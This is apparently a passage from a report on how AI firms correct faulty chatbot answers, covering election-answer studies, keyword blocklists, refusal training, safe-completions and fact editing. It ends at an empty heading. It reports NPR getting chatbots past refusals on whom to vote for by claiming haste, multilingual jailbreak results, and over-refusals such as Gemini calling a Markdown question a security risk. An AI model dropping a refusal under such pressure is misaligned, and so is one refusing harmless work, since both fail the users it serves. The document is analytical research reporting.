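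Google's summaries began to disappear on or around 2 February 2026, in the middle of the second round. Before then, an answer to an election question in a private browser window averaged 224.5 words. After that, many answers were just the message "Here are top web results for exploring this topic" and a list of links. Summaries returned on some days, including 10 to 12 February and 19 February, before the links replaced them again.

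The researchers also used a Google account with a history of reading sites that question election results. All 79 responses it received were bare links, but the researchers collected them on or after 2 February, so they can't tell whether Google would have written different summaries for such a user.

States United checked some searches on other subjects during the same period and still got summaries, so the change looks like a topic block on elections, similar to the rule that keeps Overviews off hard news. The checks were informal, though, and Google may instead have been experimenting with the page.

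Before the change, 55.6% of Google's summaries mentioned the state's official election site. Afterwards the figure was 0%, because the measure counted recommendations in the text and the responses were now lists of links with no text. The lists still had an average of 1.6 to 1.9 links to state government pages, depending on the account. The total number of links per response rose from 3.7 to 9.6.

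Voters lost guidance on which link to trust. This probably mattered little to someone who recognised their state's web address, and more to someone choosing among nine or ten unfamiliar names. The loss was especially clear when people asked for their nearest polling place. Every Google summary for that question had mentioned the state site, since an Overview can't look up an address in a precinct map.

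The block also came when there were few measured errors left to prevent. In the first round, in September and October 2025, 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained a factual error. In the second round, neither had any. Bare links can't contain a false sentence, but Google's written summaries had no errors either. The summaries may not have become error-free, because the second round used different questions and three states instead of six, and a small error rate can easily produce no errors in a sample of this size. Still, the results give no sign that Google was removing many bad answers.

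When States United asked Google AI why the format had changed, the reply listed accuracy, fewer invented claims, publishers' concerns, and making it easier to earn money from AI search. States United treats the last reason as an admission by the company, but the reply is no better evidence than ChatGPT's guesses about its blocked names. Google's actual reasons are unknown, though commercial pressure may have been among them.

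### Why the error rates differ

By autumn 2026 the main chatbots were answering voters' questions, and several studies had measured how often their answers were wrong, with results ranging from zero to more than a third. In one study, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) covered the study for NPR the day before the midterms. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the products' October answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

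Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online disinformation, had found a similar result in June. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 voter questions for each of ten states. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or wrong, and another 16% were correct but left out something a voter needed. In total, 29% had some fault, after rounding. A Forum AI test found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

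| Study | Answers collected | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | Any factual error | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | Any factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Any factual error | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Outdated or wrong | 12% |
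| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Outdated, wrong or incomplete | 29% |
| IFPG | October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| IFPG | October 2026 | Errors that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

Some of the spread comes from how the studies defined a bad answer. States United didn't count omissions as errors. In its second round, ChatGPT made no factual errors, but 88.9% of its lists of candidates for governor were incomplete. Many of those answers would have been faulty by the standard that de la Fuente and colleagues used.

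The difficulty of the questions probably matters even more. States United asked when Arizona's general election was, while De la Fuente and colleagues asked how long an Arizona voter has to resolve a problem with the signature on a ballot. Arizona had temporarily changed that deadline from five business days to five calendar days, and every model except Gemini gave the old deadline in some answers. More than half of the questions in their study concerned rules specific to one state, and they chose states where the rules had recently changed or might soon change. Their figures therefore describe performance on harder questions than the average voter would ask.

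An average also depends on which products are tested. In the IFPG study, Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each of the seven products got the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7% wrong or outdated answers. States United tested neither Claude nor Copilot. In the June test, 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Claude's Sonnet 4.6.

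Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had done some of its testing through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. This is a reasonable concern, given what AI Forensics found with Gemini in 2024. IFPG replied that it had found Claude's API and web answers similar, but this was an internal check. De la Fuente and colleagues used an API for five of their six models and acknowledge the same weakness, so their good result for Gemini, 84% in English, is weak evidence of when Google lifted the block on the Gemini website.

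Refusals can also distort error rates. Weinmann and Allen reported that 16% of the German answers about the 2025 election, and 7% of the English ones, were false or misleading. Their counts of bad answers match these percentages only if the total includes the questions that Gemini and Copilot refused. Leaving those out raises the rates to about 23% and 10%. When refusals are included in the total, a chatbot that refused every question would have an error rate of zero, and adding it to a study would make chatbots as a group look more accurate.

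Answer quality still varied by language after the blocks were gone. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. About two-thirds of the drop came from missing details, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. In Sri Lanka, however, the chatbots did slightly better in Sinhala than in English, and worst in Tamil.

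### What the chatbots still refuse

Most companies still want their chatbots to avoid telling people whom to vote for. NPR tested five chatbots in New York using three invented voters, a liberal, a conservative and an independent. According to Bot Mutiny, all five declined at first. NPR then got past most refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry". Within two or three prompts, Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative. None gave a list to the independent.

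Only Gemini refused all three voters. Google may have kept this part of its old restriction while letting Gemini answer questions about deadlines and polling places, or it may have trained the model to decline, and NPR's test can't show which.

IFPG's researchers call the other chatbots' responses "leaky refusals". Grok, for instance, replied that it couldn't and wouldn't tell the user whom to vote for, then, after one more message, gave what it called "a simple, quick list". OpenAI said that the test was designed to provoke a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude's lists had followed the criteria in the prompts. It added that requests for voting advice appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September, and that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions to handle them better.

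## What does it take to keep a blocklist accurate?

Someone has to keep checking that each blocklist entry still matches the right queries as people's wording, the news and the model change. Copilot's election block weakened within three months in 2024, either because Microsoft loosened it on purpose or because the rules stopped matching.

The work starts when someone reports a bad answer. An employee decides how wide a pattern to block, tests the new entry on real queries and arranges translations. The company then releases the entry to its products, reviews it now and then, and retires it once the fault is gone. Companies rarely describe this process, so most of the evidence comes from outsiders who extracted a list from a program or tested the same block for years.

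### From a complaint to an entry

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. It drew violent and sexual images, including demons and monsters alongside terms related to abortion rights. *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (The Decoder, 2024) reports that Jones told Microsoft in December 2023 and asked it to withdraw the product, but the company kept it running. He wrote to US senators in January and to the Federal Trade Commission in March.

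By 8 March, days after Jones showed the images to the broadcaster CNBC, the tool was blocking "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. Stuff (2024) tried the prompts and confirmed that they no longer worked. They had kept working for about three months after Jones's report before the tool blocked them.

Microsoft put some thought into its blocklist entries. Copilot also rejected the misspelling "pro choce", according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*. Blocking both sides of the abortion debate avoided the kind of imbalance that Alexa later showed between Trump and Harris.

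But the blocklist entries addressed the prompts in the complaint more than the underlying fault. Neowin reports that CNBC could still get a picture of the Disney character Elsa in front of wrecked buildings, and images of bodies with "mutated faces" by asking for a car accident. The model evidently would still draw gore and copyrighted characters when the prompt had nothing to do with abortion or cannabis.

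The same entries would also block a harmless prompt from someone designing a leaflet for a pro-life group. Blocked users saw a warning that repeated violations could lead to automatic suspension, along with an invitation to report mistakes. A company needs those reports because complaints about bad answers reveal only the prompts that the blocklist missed, and people who get no answer often don't know that a rule is responsible.

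If the first blocklist entry is too narrow, the company may overreact when people get around it. Microsoft banned the insult "Microslop" on its Copilot server on Discord, a chat service. Users soon posted altered spellings, and PC Gamer reports that Microsoft restricted access to the server instead of adding the new spellings to its list.

Sometimes the fault also reappears after the reported query stops returning bad results. In 2012 the researcher Safiya Umoja Noble wrote that a Google search for "Black girls" returned a pornographic site as its first result. Such sites soon disappeared from the results for that phrase, but The Markup later found that Google had not fixed the underlying problem.

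### Words inside other words

The crudest keyword rule blocks any text that contains a given string of letters, even inside a longer word. A rule for "sex" then blocks "Essex" and "sextet". Engineers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscene word. In 1996, a filter at the internet provider AOL stopped the town's residents from creating accounts.

Matching only whole words keeps a filter from blocking "Scunthorpe", but the filter will still block innocent uses of an ordinary word that has a second meaning. The Chinese streaming app Sina Show had "Jasmine" on its blocklist because of a pro-democracy movement in 2011. The South China Morning Post's *How Chinese video sites self-censor everything from stand-up comedians to karaoke singers* pointed out that the entry could also block many innocent messages, presumably including some about tea.

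The software also has to know where a word ends. This is hard in Chinese, which puts no spaces between words, and in code, where programmers often join words with underscores. That difficulty may explain some of the trouble with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that suggests code as its user types. Microsoft owns GitHub, but this Copilot is a different product from the chatbot and the image generator.

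In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that GitHub Copilot came with a hidden list of 1,170 words. If one appeared in the user's code or the model's suggestion, Copilot offered nothing. GitHub had stored the words as hashes, which are codes that a program calculates from text. Hashes can't simply be reversed, so decoding the list meant trying candidate words until their hashes matched.

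According to NYU's *Banned*, the list included offensive terms, but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there more to spare the company embarrassment than to protect users, noting that nobody wants to be the subject of the next viral thread about an AI going wrong. Dolan-Gavitt also called the whole approach "not a very sophisticated" one.

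Hashing a blocklist hides the slurs on it, but it also means users have to guess why the tool stops. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, a discussion on GitHub, programmers complained that suggestions stopped in files containing "gender" or "sex". One of them worked in the fashion industry, where software has to record customers' age and gender. A single false match can stop suggestions for most of a file, so this user may have lost much of what they were paying for.

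Users were still reporting the fault around January 2025, in a thread on the discussion site Lemmy titled *Copilot purposely stops working on code that contains hardcoded banned words*. One wrote that the tool also stopped working on names beginning with "trans_", their abbreviation for "transaction". If the software treats an underscore as the end of a word, "trans" would match an entry on the list. These are anonymous complaints, and GitHub may have changed the list since 2021, but several people describe the same behaviour.

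### Testing and translating

The easiest way to find such mistakes before customers do is to run a new rule over past queries and read what it would have blocked. If GitHub had tested "gender" on a few thousand files of ordinary business software, it would presumably have found many harmless matches.

A small test can still be misleading. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 randomly chosen queries that the rule would block and finds no harmless ones. If 6% of all the queries the rule blocks were harmless, the chance of finding none would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. So the reviewer can be fairly confident that the harmless share is below 6%, but not that it is close to zero. To be as confident that it is below 1%, they would have to read about 300 queries and find no harmless ones.

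Testing a blocklist on past queries also can't show how it will handle later events. Google's autocomplete rule on political violence would have passed any such test in June 2024, a month before the shooting in Butler.

A rule that works in English can fail in another language, so each translation needs its own test. The German for "election" is "Wahl", but Germans usually write compounds such as "Bundestagswahl" (federal election) and "Europawahl" (European election). A rule that matches only the whole word "Wahl" misses both, while one that matches those letters anywhere also blocks "Auswahl", which means "selection" and is common on shopping sites. Someone who knows German has to write a new rule instead of translating the English one. It is unknown whether compounds had anything to do with Copilot's low refusal rate in German.

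YY, a Chinese live-streaming app, put more effort into covering different languages. According to Citizen Lab's *Censored Commemoration* (2019), YY added 306 entries about the Tiananmen Square massacre between January and May 2019. Of these, 188 were in the simplified characters used in mainland China, 98 in the traditional characters common in Hong Kong, 16 in English and four in numerals.

### Releasing an entry to the right products

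A company with several products may add a blocklist entry to some of them and forget the others. In another copy of the Lemmy thread, a user tested GitHub Copilot and found that its automatic suggestions failed on gender while its chat feature did not. GitHub may have had a reason to treat the two features differently, but customers see a single product that handles the subject inconsistently.

An entry can also spread to a product where it makes little sense. In August 2026 a Reddit user reported that Google Photos would not search their own pictures for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", although cannabis was legal where they lived. Searches for beer and cigarettes worked. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) suggests that Google had applied filters meant for chatbot prompts to Ask Photos, its AI search feature. That is plausible,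 but the user said the older search, which has no AI chatbot, also failed, and Google had not yet commented.

Users can rarely tell when a filter has changed. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, September 2026) collected complaints that a late August update to the Gemini app had made it refuse harmless fiction and call a question about Markdown, a simple format for text documents, a "security risk". Google's release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models".

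The users blamed the update and thought the filter was reacting to isolated words. Their posts are weak evidence, since people who get normal answers don't post about them. A tester had complained on 9 August, before the update, that Gemini's filters blocked harmless creative work while letting explicit images through, so some of the trouble was probably older. If Google had listed changes to its filters, users could have checked whether the update was to blame.

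### How fast lists change

The best records of how blocklists change come from Chinese chat and streaming apps. Several apps kept their lists on the user's device, so researchers could copy every entry instead of guessing words and testing them. For *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues reverse-engineered four apps and checked three of them for new lists every hour in early 2015.

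| List | Period observed in 2015 | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| YY, words that stop a message | 7 February–17 May | 21 |
| YY, words replaced with asterisks | 7 February–17 May | 3 |
| 9158, chat | 24 February–17 May | 8 |
| Sina Show, downloaded list | 11 March–17 May | 0 |
| GuaGua | None: the app downloads no updates | – |

YY's main list had 13,482 entries and changed about once every five days, mostly in response to online scams. Political events caused some of the other changes. YY added the names of Chinese Christian songs to its asterisk list on 23 April and removed them a week later, perhaps because of a controversy over church demolitions. The streaming app 9158 was slower, adding the name of Zhou Yongkang, a former security chief, on 6 May, more than a month after the authorities had charged him with corruption.

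Companies generally add entries faster than they remove them. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020) reports that YY added 45 terms about the new coronavirus on 31 December 2019, one day after doctors in Wuhan tried to warn people. YY removed five of them in February, according to South China Morning Post's *WeChat reportedly censors messages about coronavirus even when they're true*. By mid-February, Citizen Lab had found 516 blocked combinations of words on the messaging app WeChat. Some of them blocked messages stating neutral facts, such as the news that the virus was passing between people in Wuhan.

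Blocklist operators remove some entries once the event that prompted them is over. In 2013, Citizen Lab tested 4,256 terms on Weibo, a Chinese social network. It found 783 blocked on 6 June, just after the Tiananmen anniversary, and 707 on 29 June, according to its report *Due to relevant laws, regulations, and policies, some search results were not displayed* (2013). Most of the terms Weibo unblocked in June were about the anniversary. By 23 July Weibo had unblocked another 46, according to Citizen Lab's *Visualizing Changes in Censorship* (2013).

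The core terms for the subject stay blocked all year, however, and more are added around each anniversary. All the dated examples from YY's 2019 additions are from 28 to 31 May. They include "candlelight vigil", "Victoria Park", the site of the Hong Kong vigil, and "marathon team", added after a symbolic run that April. These terms all have other uses, so a running club on YY would have had trouble discussing its plans.

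This kind of upkeep takes a lot of work even when the subject isn't political. French schools and others use a list called UT1 to block unsuitable websites. Its adult section has about 3.7 million entries, and its maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates the list two or three times a week with help from other people and software, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). Web addresses are also easier to review than phrases, because a reviewer can open the page, whereas a phrase's meaning depends on who is using it.

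### When the government wants the list

Chinese apps have to censor, but the government doesn't seem to give them a list of what to block. The law names broad subjects, such as "disrupting social order", and makes companies liable for what users post. A company that lets too much through can lose its licence. In 2014, during a campaign against online pornography, the authorities fined Sina, a Chinese internet company, 5.1 million yuan and temporarily revoked some of its licences. The Munk School at the University of Toronto says that companies largely decide for themselves what to censor.

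That explains why the lists have few entries in common. It also allows for other motives. Citizen Lab's *Harmonized Histories* (2016) found that the streaming apps blocked the names of their competitors. YY, for example, added the web address of a rival, Bobo, to its blocklist in February 2015.

A company that patches its own chatbot can check an entry by looking at the answer it withholds, and remove the entry if the answer is now fine. That test doesn't work for a state-mandated entry, which may be there to stop people from reading something true. A better model would not make such an entry unnecessary. Regulators punish companies for letting banned answers through but seldom for blocking too much, so staff have good reason to choose a wider pattern and little reason to remove it later.

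### Old lists in new places

Lists often outlast the people and products they started with. Sina Show had one built-in list of 1,224 entries and another of 910, but its code used only 108 of them. GuaGua's 58 entries were an almost exact copy of a list from about 2004 in Sina UC, an older chat program, with one word added. Both founders of GuaGua had worked on that program or for its owner. GuaGua never downloaded updates, so its list contained no references to events.

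The most consequential reuse of a list was in filtering C4, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train language models. To remove offensive text, its makers excluded every page containing any word on an existing list of "bad" words. That list was created to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete, so a mistaken entry that had hidden only a suggestion there removed whole pages from C4.

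*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined the pages that the filter had removed. The team sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into groups by subject, and only about 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations, with words such as "lesbian" and "gay". When the team read 50 removed pages for each of those two words, 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

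The filter also removed 42% of the pages that were probably in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Software estimated each page's dialect, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but modest errors couldn't explain a gap this large.

Deleting a bad entry from a query-level blocklist restores the answers it blocked. The C4 list filters pages out of training data, so removing a word from it doesn't change a model that has already finished training without the pages that word excluded.

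### Deciding when an entry can go

At five minutes per entry, one person could review GitHub's list of 1,170 words in about two and a half working weeks. Reviewers need a record of why each entry was added, including the answer that prompted it and the model that gave that answer. Without this record, a reviewer who finds "liberal" on the list can't tell what might go wrong if they delete it, and will probably leave it there.

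A new model can make an entry unnecessary without anyone noticing, because the block stops the query before it reaches the model. The company has no new answer to judge, and users have none to give feedback on. The same update can also leave the list incomplete. Suppose an old model fails on ten wordings and the company blocks all ten. The new model handles four of those correctly but fails on eight that aren't blocked. The company now needs 14 entries but has only six of them, and its other four entries block good answers. The blocks still trigger as often as before, so their statistics look normal.

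To catch this, the deployer has to test each new model with the blocks off, using a fixed set of queries that includes both the blocked wordings and similar ones, and have people grade the answers before release. This is much the same work as testing a new entry, but it has to be repeated for every model update.

Google Photos is the best-known case of an entry that stayed on a blocklist. In 2015 the software engineer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label, as PhoneArena's *Google Photos tags dark-skinned people as gorillas, executive apologizes* reported at the time. The company also promised longer-term work, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

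Eight years later, The New York Times searched a collection of 44 pictures in the app. Searches for cats and kangaroos worked, but searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys returned nothing. Apple's photo app similarly found "gorilla" only when the word itself appeared in a picture, such as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. According to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), Google said that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm", so it had kept the block deliberately. But outsiders can't tell whether the model would still make the mistake, because the app hides the only label that would reveal it.

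A test of other Google software suggests that the fault was wider than one label. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril describes giving Google Vision, an image-labelling service for developers, two versions of a picture of cartoon characters. The service added the label "Mammals" only to the version with darker skin, and a block on "gorilla" would not have prevented that. The test doesn't prove that Google Photos had the same fault, because it used drawings and Google Vision is a separate product.

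Google handled another bad label differently. In 2020 its software labelled a thermometer as a "gun" when a dark-skinned hand was holding it, and as a "tool" when the hand was lighter. Google kept the "gun" label but began to show it only when the software was highly certain. A similar threshold for "gorilla" would let people find their zoo photos again, but with some risk, however small, of repeating the original insult.

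## Does changing the model fix more than blocking the question?

Google's limit on the "gun" label and its block on "gorilla" control what users see, but they don't stop the software from mislabeling photos. Changing the model might, but how many related errors that fixes, and how many good answers it makes worse, depends on the method.

### Training the model to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse by collecting requests it should decline, pairing them with refusals, and adjusting the model until it produces similar replies. A further round of training usually rewards the model for declining such requests and for answering harmless ones. The model can then decline new requests that resemble those used in training, because it doesn't rely on a list of wordings.

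But the resemblance may lie more in a request's tone than in what it asks for. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests given to o3, an OpenAI model trained in this way. Both asked for the same figures about setting off a firework charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light". The researchers, who work at OpenAI, blame training that centres on the user's apparent intention. A keyword rule that blocked the material's name would have stopped both requests, along with any question from a licensed display operator that named it.

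Trained refusals also work better in some languages than in others. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 translated harmful questions. Both were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text as in widely used ones. OpenAI has since replaced those models, so the ratio is out of date, but the pattern resembles the uneven coverage of Copilot's election block in 2024.

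More recent work has not changed the general verdict. *ALTSTEER* (2026) calls safety training based on refusals "shallow and brittle", citing earlier research rather than a new test. Intensifying this training makes the model refuse more harmless questions. On a subject like virology, a company that trains a model only to answer or refuse has to choose between turning students away and sometimes giving dangerous detail.

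### Rewarding a safe answer instead

OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5 in August 2025, is to judge the answer and not the person asking. It calls the method safe-completions. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. In the next stage, software scores each reply that the model produces during training. The reward is

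r = h × s

where *h* is how helpful the reply is and *s* is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. With made-up scores, a step-by-step guide might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An overview of commonly known methods might get 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7, so training pushes the model towards the overview. Because the two scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a clearly dangerous answer.

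To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They gave both versions about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, collected four answers to each, and had another model grade them. The safe-completion version was safer on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a good or a bad purpose. On prompts with an openly bad purpose, it was about as safe as the other version overall, though slightly worse on illicit behaviour. Its safe answers to those prompts scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it explained the risks or offered an alternative where the other version just refused.

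OpenAI was testing its own method against its own policy, so it is useful that human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing the policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The gain in safety is small, and most of the benefit goes to users who would otherwise have been refused.

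The remaining mistakes were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the method can't account for the whole improvement.

The main experiments did not test the same question in many wordings, so they can't show whether safe-completions solve the problem with the firework requests. There is some reason to expect an improvement, because answers that give the same figures are equally dangerous however the request is worded. GPT-5 declined to give figures for the engineering-style request and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, but that is only one example.

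This kind of training also does little to fix ordinary mistakes. ChatGPT's claim in 2024 that no EU member had compulsory voting was false, but safety policies don't forbid that sort of content. Correcting it requires changing what the model states as fact.

### Rewriting one fact

The best-known early method for correcting a single fact is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their standard example is the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. They wanted to change a model so that it placed the tower in Paris. (Editing in a falsehood makes a good test, because the model can't have picked up the new answer already.)

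They first had to find where the model stored the fact. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer turns every word or part of a word into a new list of numbers. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, on a sentence about a subject such as the Space Needle, then ran it again with the subject's numbers scrambled, which usually made the answer wrong. Then they repeated the scrambled run while restoring one list at a time. Across 1,000 facts, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single list in a middle layer, at the last part of the subject's name, raised it by an average of 8.7 points.

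In that part of the model, a table of numbers called a weight matrix works rather like a lookup table. Multiplying the matrix *W* by a list of numbers that represents "Space Needle" gives another list, which leads the model to "Seattle". ROME replaces *W* with

W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here *k*, the key, is the list of numbers that represents the subject. The researchers averaged it over 50 short random openings, so that it wouldn't depend on the words before the name. *C* summarises the keys that *W* normally receives, estimated from Wikipedia text, and *C*⁻¹ is its inverse, which steers the change away from directions that many other keys use. The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The last symbol, Λ, is a column that sets the size and direction of the change:

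Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The target *v* is the list of numbers that *W* should now give for the Space Needle. The researchers find it by trial and adjustment, looking for a list that makes the model output "Paris" but hardly changes how it completes "Space Needle is a". Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is *v*, so the edited model now places the Space Needle in Paris.

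A small example shows the side effects. Suppose each list has only two numbers and *C* is set so that it changes nothing. Let the Space Needle's key *k* be (1, 0), the old output for "Seattle" be (2, 1), and the target for "Paris" be (0, 3). Then Λ is (−2, 2). A subject whose key is (0, 1) has no overlap with *k*, so its output stays the same. But a subject whose key is (0.6, 0.8) overlaps by 0.6, so its output moves by (−1.2, 1.2). If that subject is another Seattle landmark, the edit has also moved its output part of the way towards the target for "Paris".

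Meng and colleagues therefore tested whether the edited model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one for the wording used in the edit, whether it did so for paraphrases, and whether it kept the old answer for similar subjects that should not have changed. On 7,500 invented facts, ROME passed 100% of the tests on the edit's wording, 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on similar subjects. The unedited model scored 78.1% on similar subjects, so ROME did little damage there. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact also passed 100% of the tests on the edit's wording, but only 40.4% on similar subjects. A more restrained form of fine-tuning protected similar subjects better but passed only 48.7% of the tests on paraphrases.

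Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a research tool, although these results made fact editing look like the ideal repair. ROME changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Editing where the Space Needle is doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle," which needs its own edit. An edited model can also produce false details to go with the new fact. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie a doctor, GPT-2 XL credited him with inventing the first vaccine.

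### How edits hold up in use

The tests in 2022 compared probabilities, and a model can rank "Paris" above "Seattle" without giving a usable answer. Later researchers often used teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct answer up to each word and checking whether it predicts the next one. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested editing methods on real questions that a model had got wrong, and let the model write its own answers. Six methods averaged 38.5% success on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

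Much of the difference came from what the model wrote after the right answer. Older tests cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so they did not score the rest. In one case, the question was when April Fools' Day ends at noon. The correct answer was "April 1st", but the edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". For ROME on Llama-3-8b, letting the answer run to its natural end lowered the success rate from 95.4% to 47.8%. Adding ordinary instructions before the question raised it to 55.6%, so the exact figure depends a good deal on the set-up.

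Rewording the questions lowered the results further. With single edits on Llama-3-8b, ROME succeeded on 69.1% of the original questions and 57.0% of reworded ones. Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another, as a company correcting its errors might. Success with ROME fell to 0.1%, and the model no longer gave acceptable answers to unrelated questions, because each edit disturbed the earlier ones and the damage accumulated.

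Newer methods handle long series of edits better. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) describes GLIME, which repeats some earlier edits while making each new one and avoids changing the model in directions those edits used. It also trains the model to prefer good answers to unrelated prompts. After editing with GLIME, Llama-3.1-8B was tested on one set of questions by letting it write freely. It gave the new answer to 83.0% of the original wordings and 80.0% of the paraphrases, but only 37.9% of its answers to unrelated questions passed the test for being unchanged. On a second set, the figures were 67.0%, 59.8% and 13.3%.

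| Test | Edits | How success was judged | Edited wording | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, ROME | One at a time | New answer more probable than old | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, ROME | One at a time | Full written answer | 69.1% | 57.0% | – |
| Yang and colleagues, ROME | 1,000 in a row | Full written answer | 0.1% | – | 0% |
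| Jung and colleagues, GLIME, first set | Whole set in a row | Written answer | 83.0% | 80.0% | 37.9% |
| Jung and colleagues, GLIME, second set | Whole set in a row | Written answer | 67.0% | 59.8% | 13.3% |

The tests used different models and questions, so the rows show a rough pattern and not a ranking.

Claims about how many edits a model can take vary widely. *HiEdit* (2026) reports successful updates even after 20,000 edits. With the method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a Llama model's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. The second study scored how well the model followed instructions, which is a harder test than producing the right word. A model can produce the right word and still answer badly. In one of *HiEdit*'s own examples, a model asked which series the Hyundai i20 belongs to correctly wrote "supermini", then twice asked and answered a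 muddled question of its own, which a customer would probably report as a fault.

An edit may also attach the new answer to a name without changing much else. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes models edited to say that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux was English. When given the opening "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the edited models still tended to continue with "English". On one set of facts, an editing method called MEMIT produced the new answer for 98.2% of ordinary prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. The paper's claim that all nine methods tested "collapse entirely" is too strong, because on another of its four sets MEMIT produced the new answer for only 6.2% of negated prompts. Small models sometimes ignore "not" even without editing, so editing may not have caused every failure.

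In their other test, whose result is harder to explain away, they asked an edited model whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. Qwen2.5-7B, edited with MEMIT, produced the new answer 93.4% of the time when completing the sentence, but got only 37.3% of the true-or-false questions right. So a company that corrects a model's answer to "Which EU countries have compulsory voting?" might still get a wrong answer to "Is it true that no EU country has compulsory voting?"

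Later training can undo an edit too. Many companies take a finished model and fine-tune it for their own work. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of models, edits and fine-tuning. In the worst of one group of results, the success rate of 1,000 edits to a Llama 2 model fell from 93.2% to 50.5% after fine-tuning on unrelated questions. Other combinations hardly changed. The success rate of 1,000 edits made with MEMIT to an older model, GPT-J, went from 99.1% to 98.7% after full fine-tuning. A company would have to test its edits again after each round of training to know whether they had survived. The same fine-tuning would not change a blocklist outside the model, though the blocklist would need testing for other reasons.

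### Removing what the model has learned

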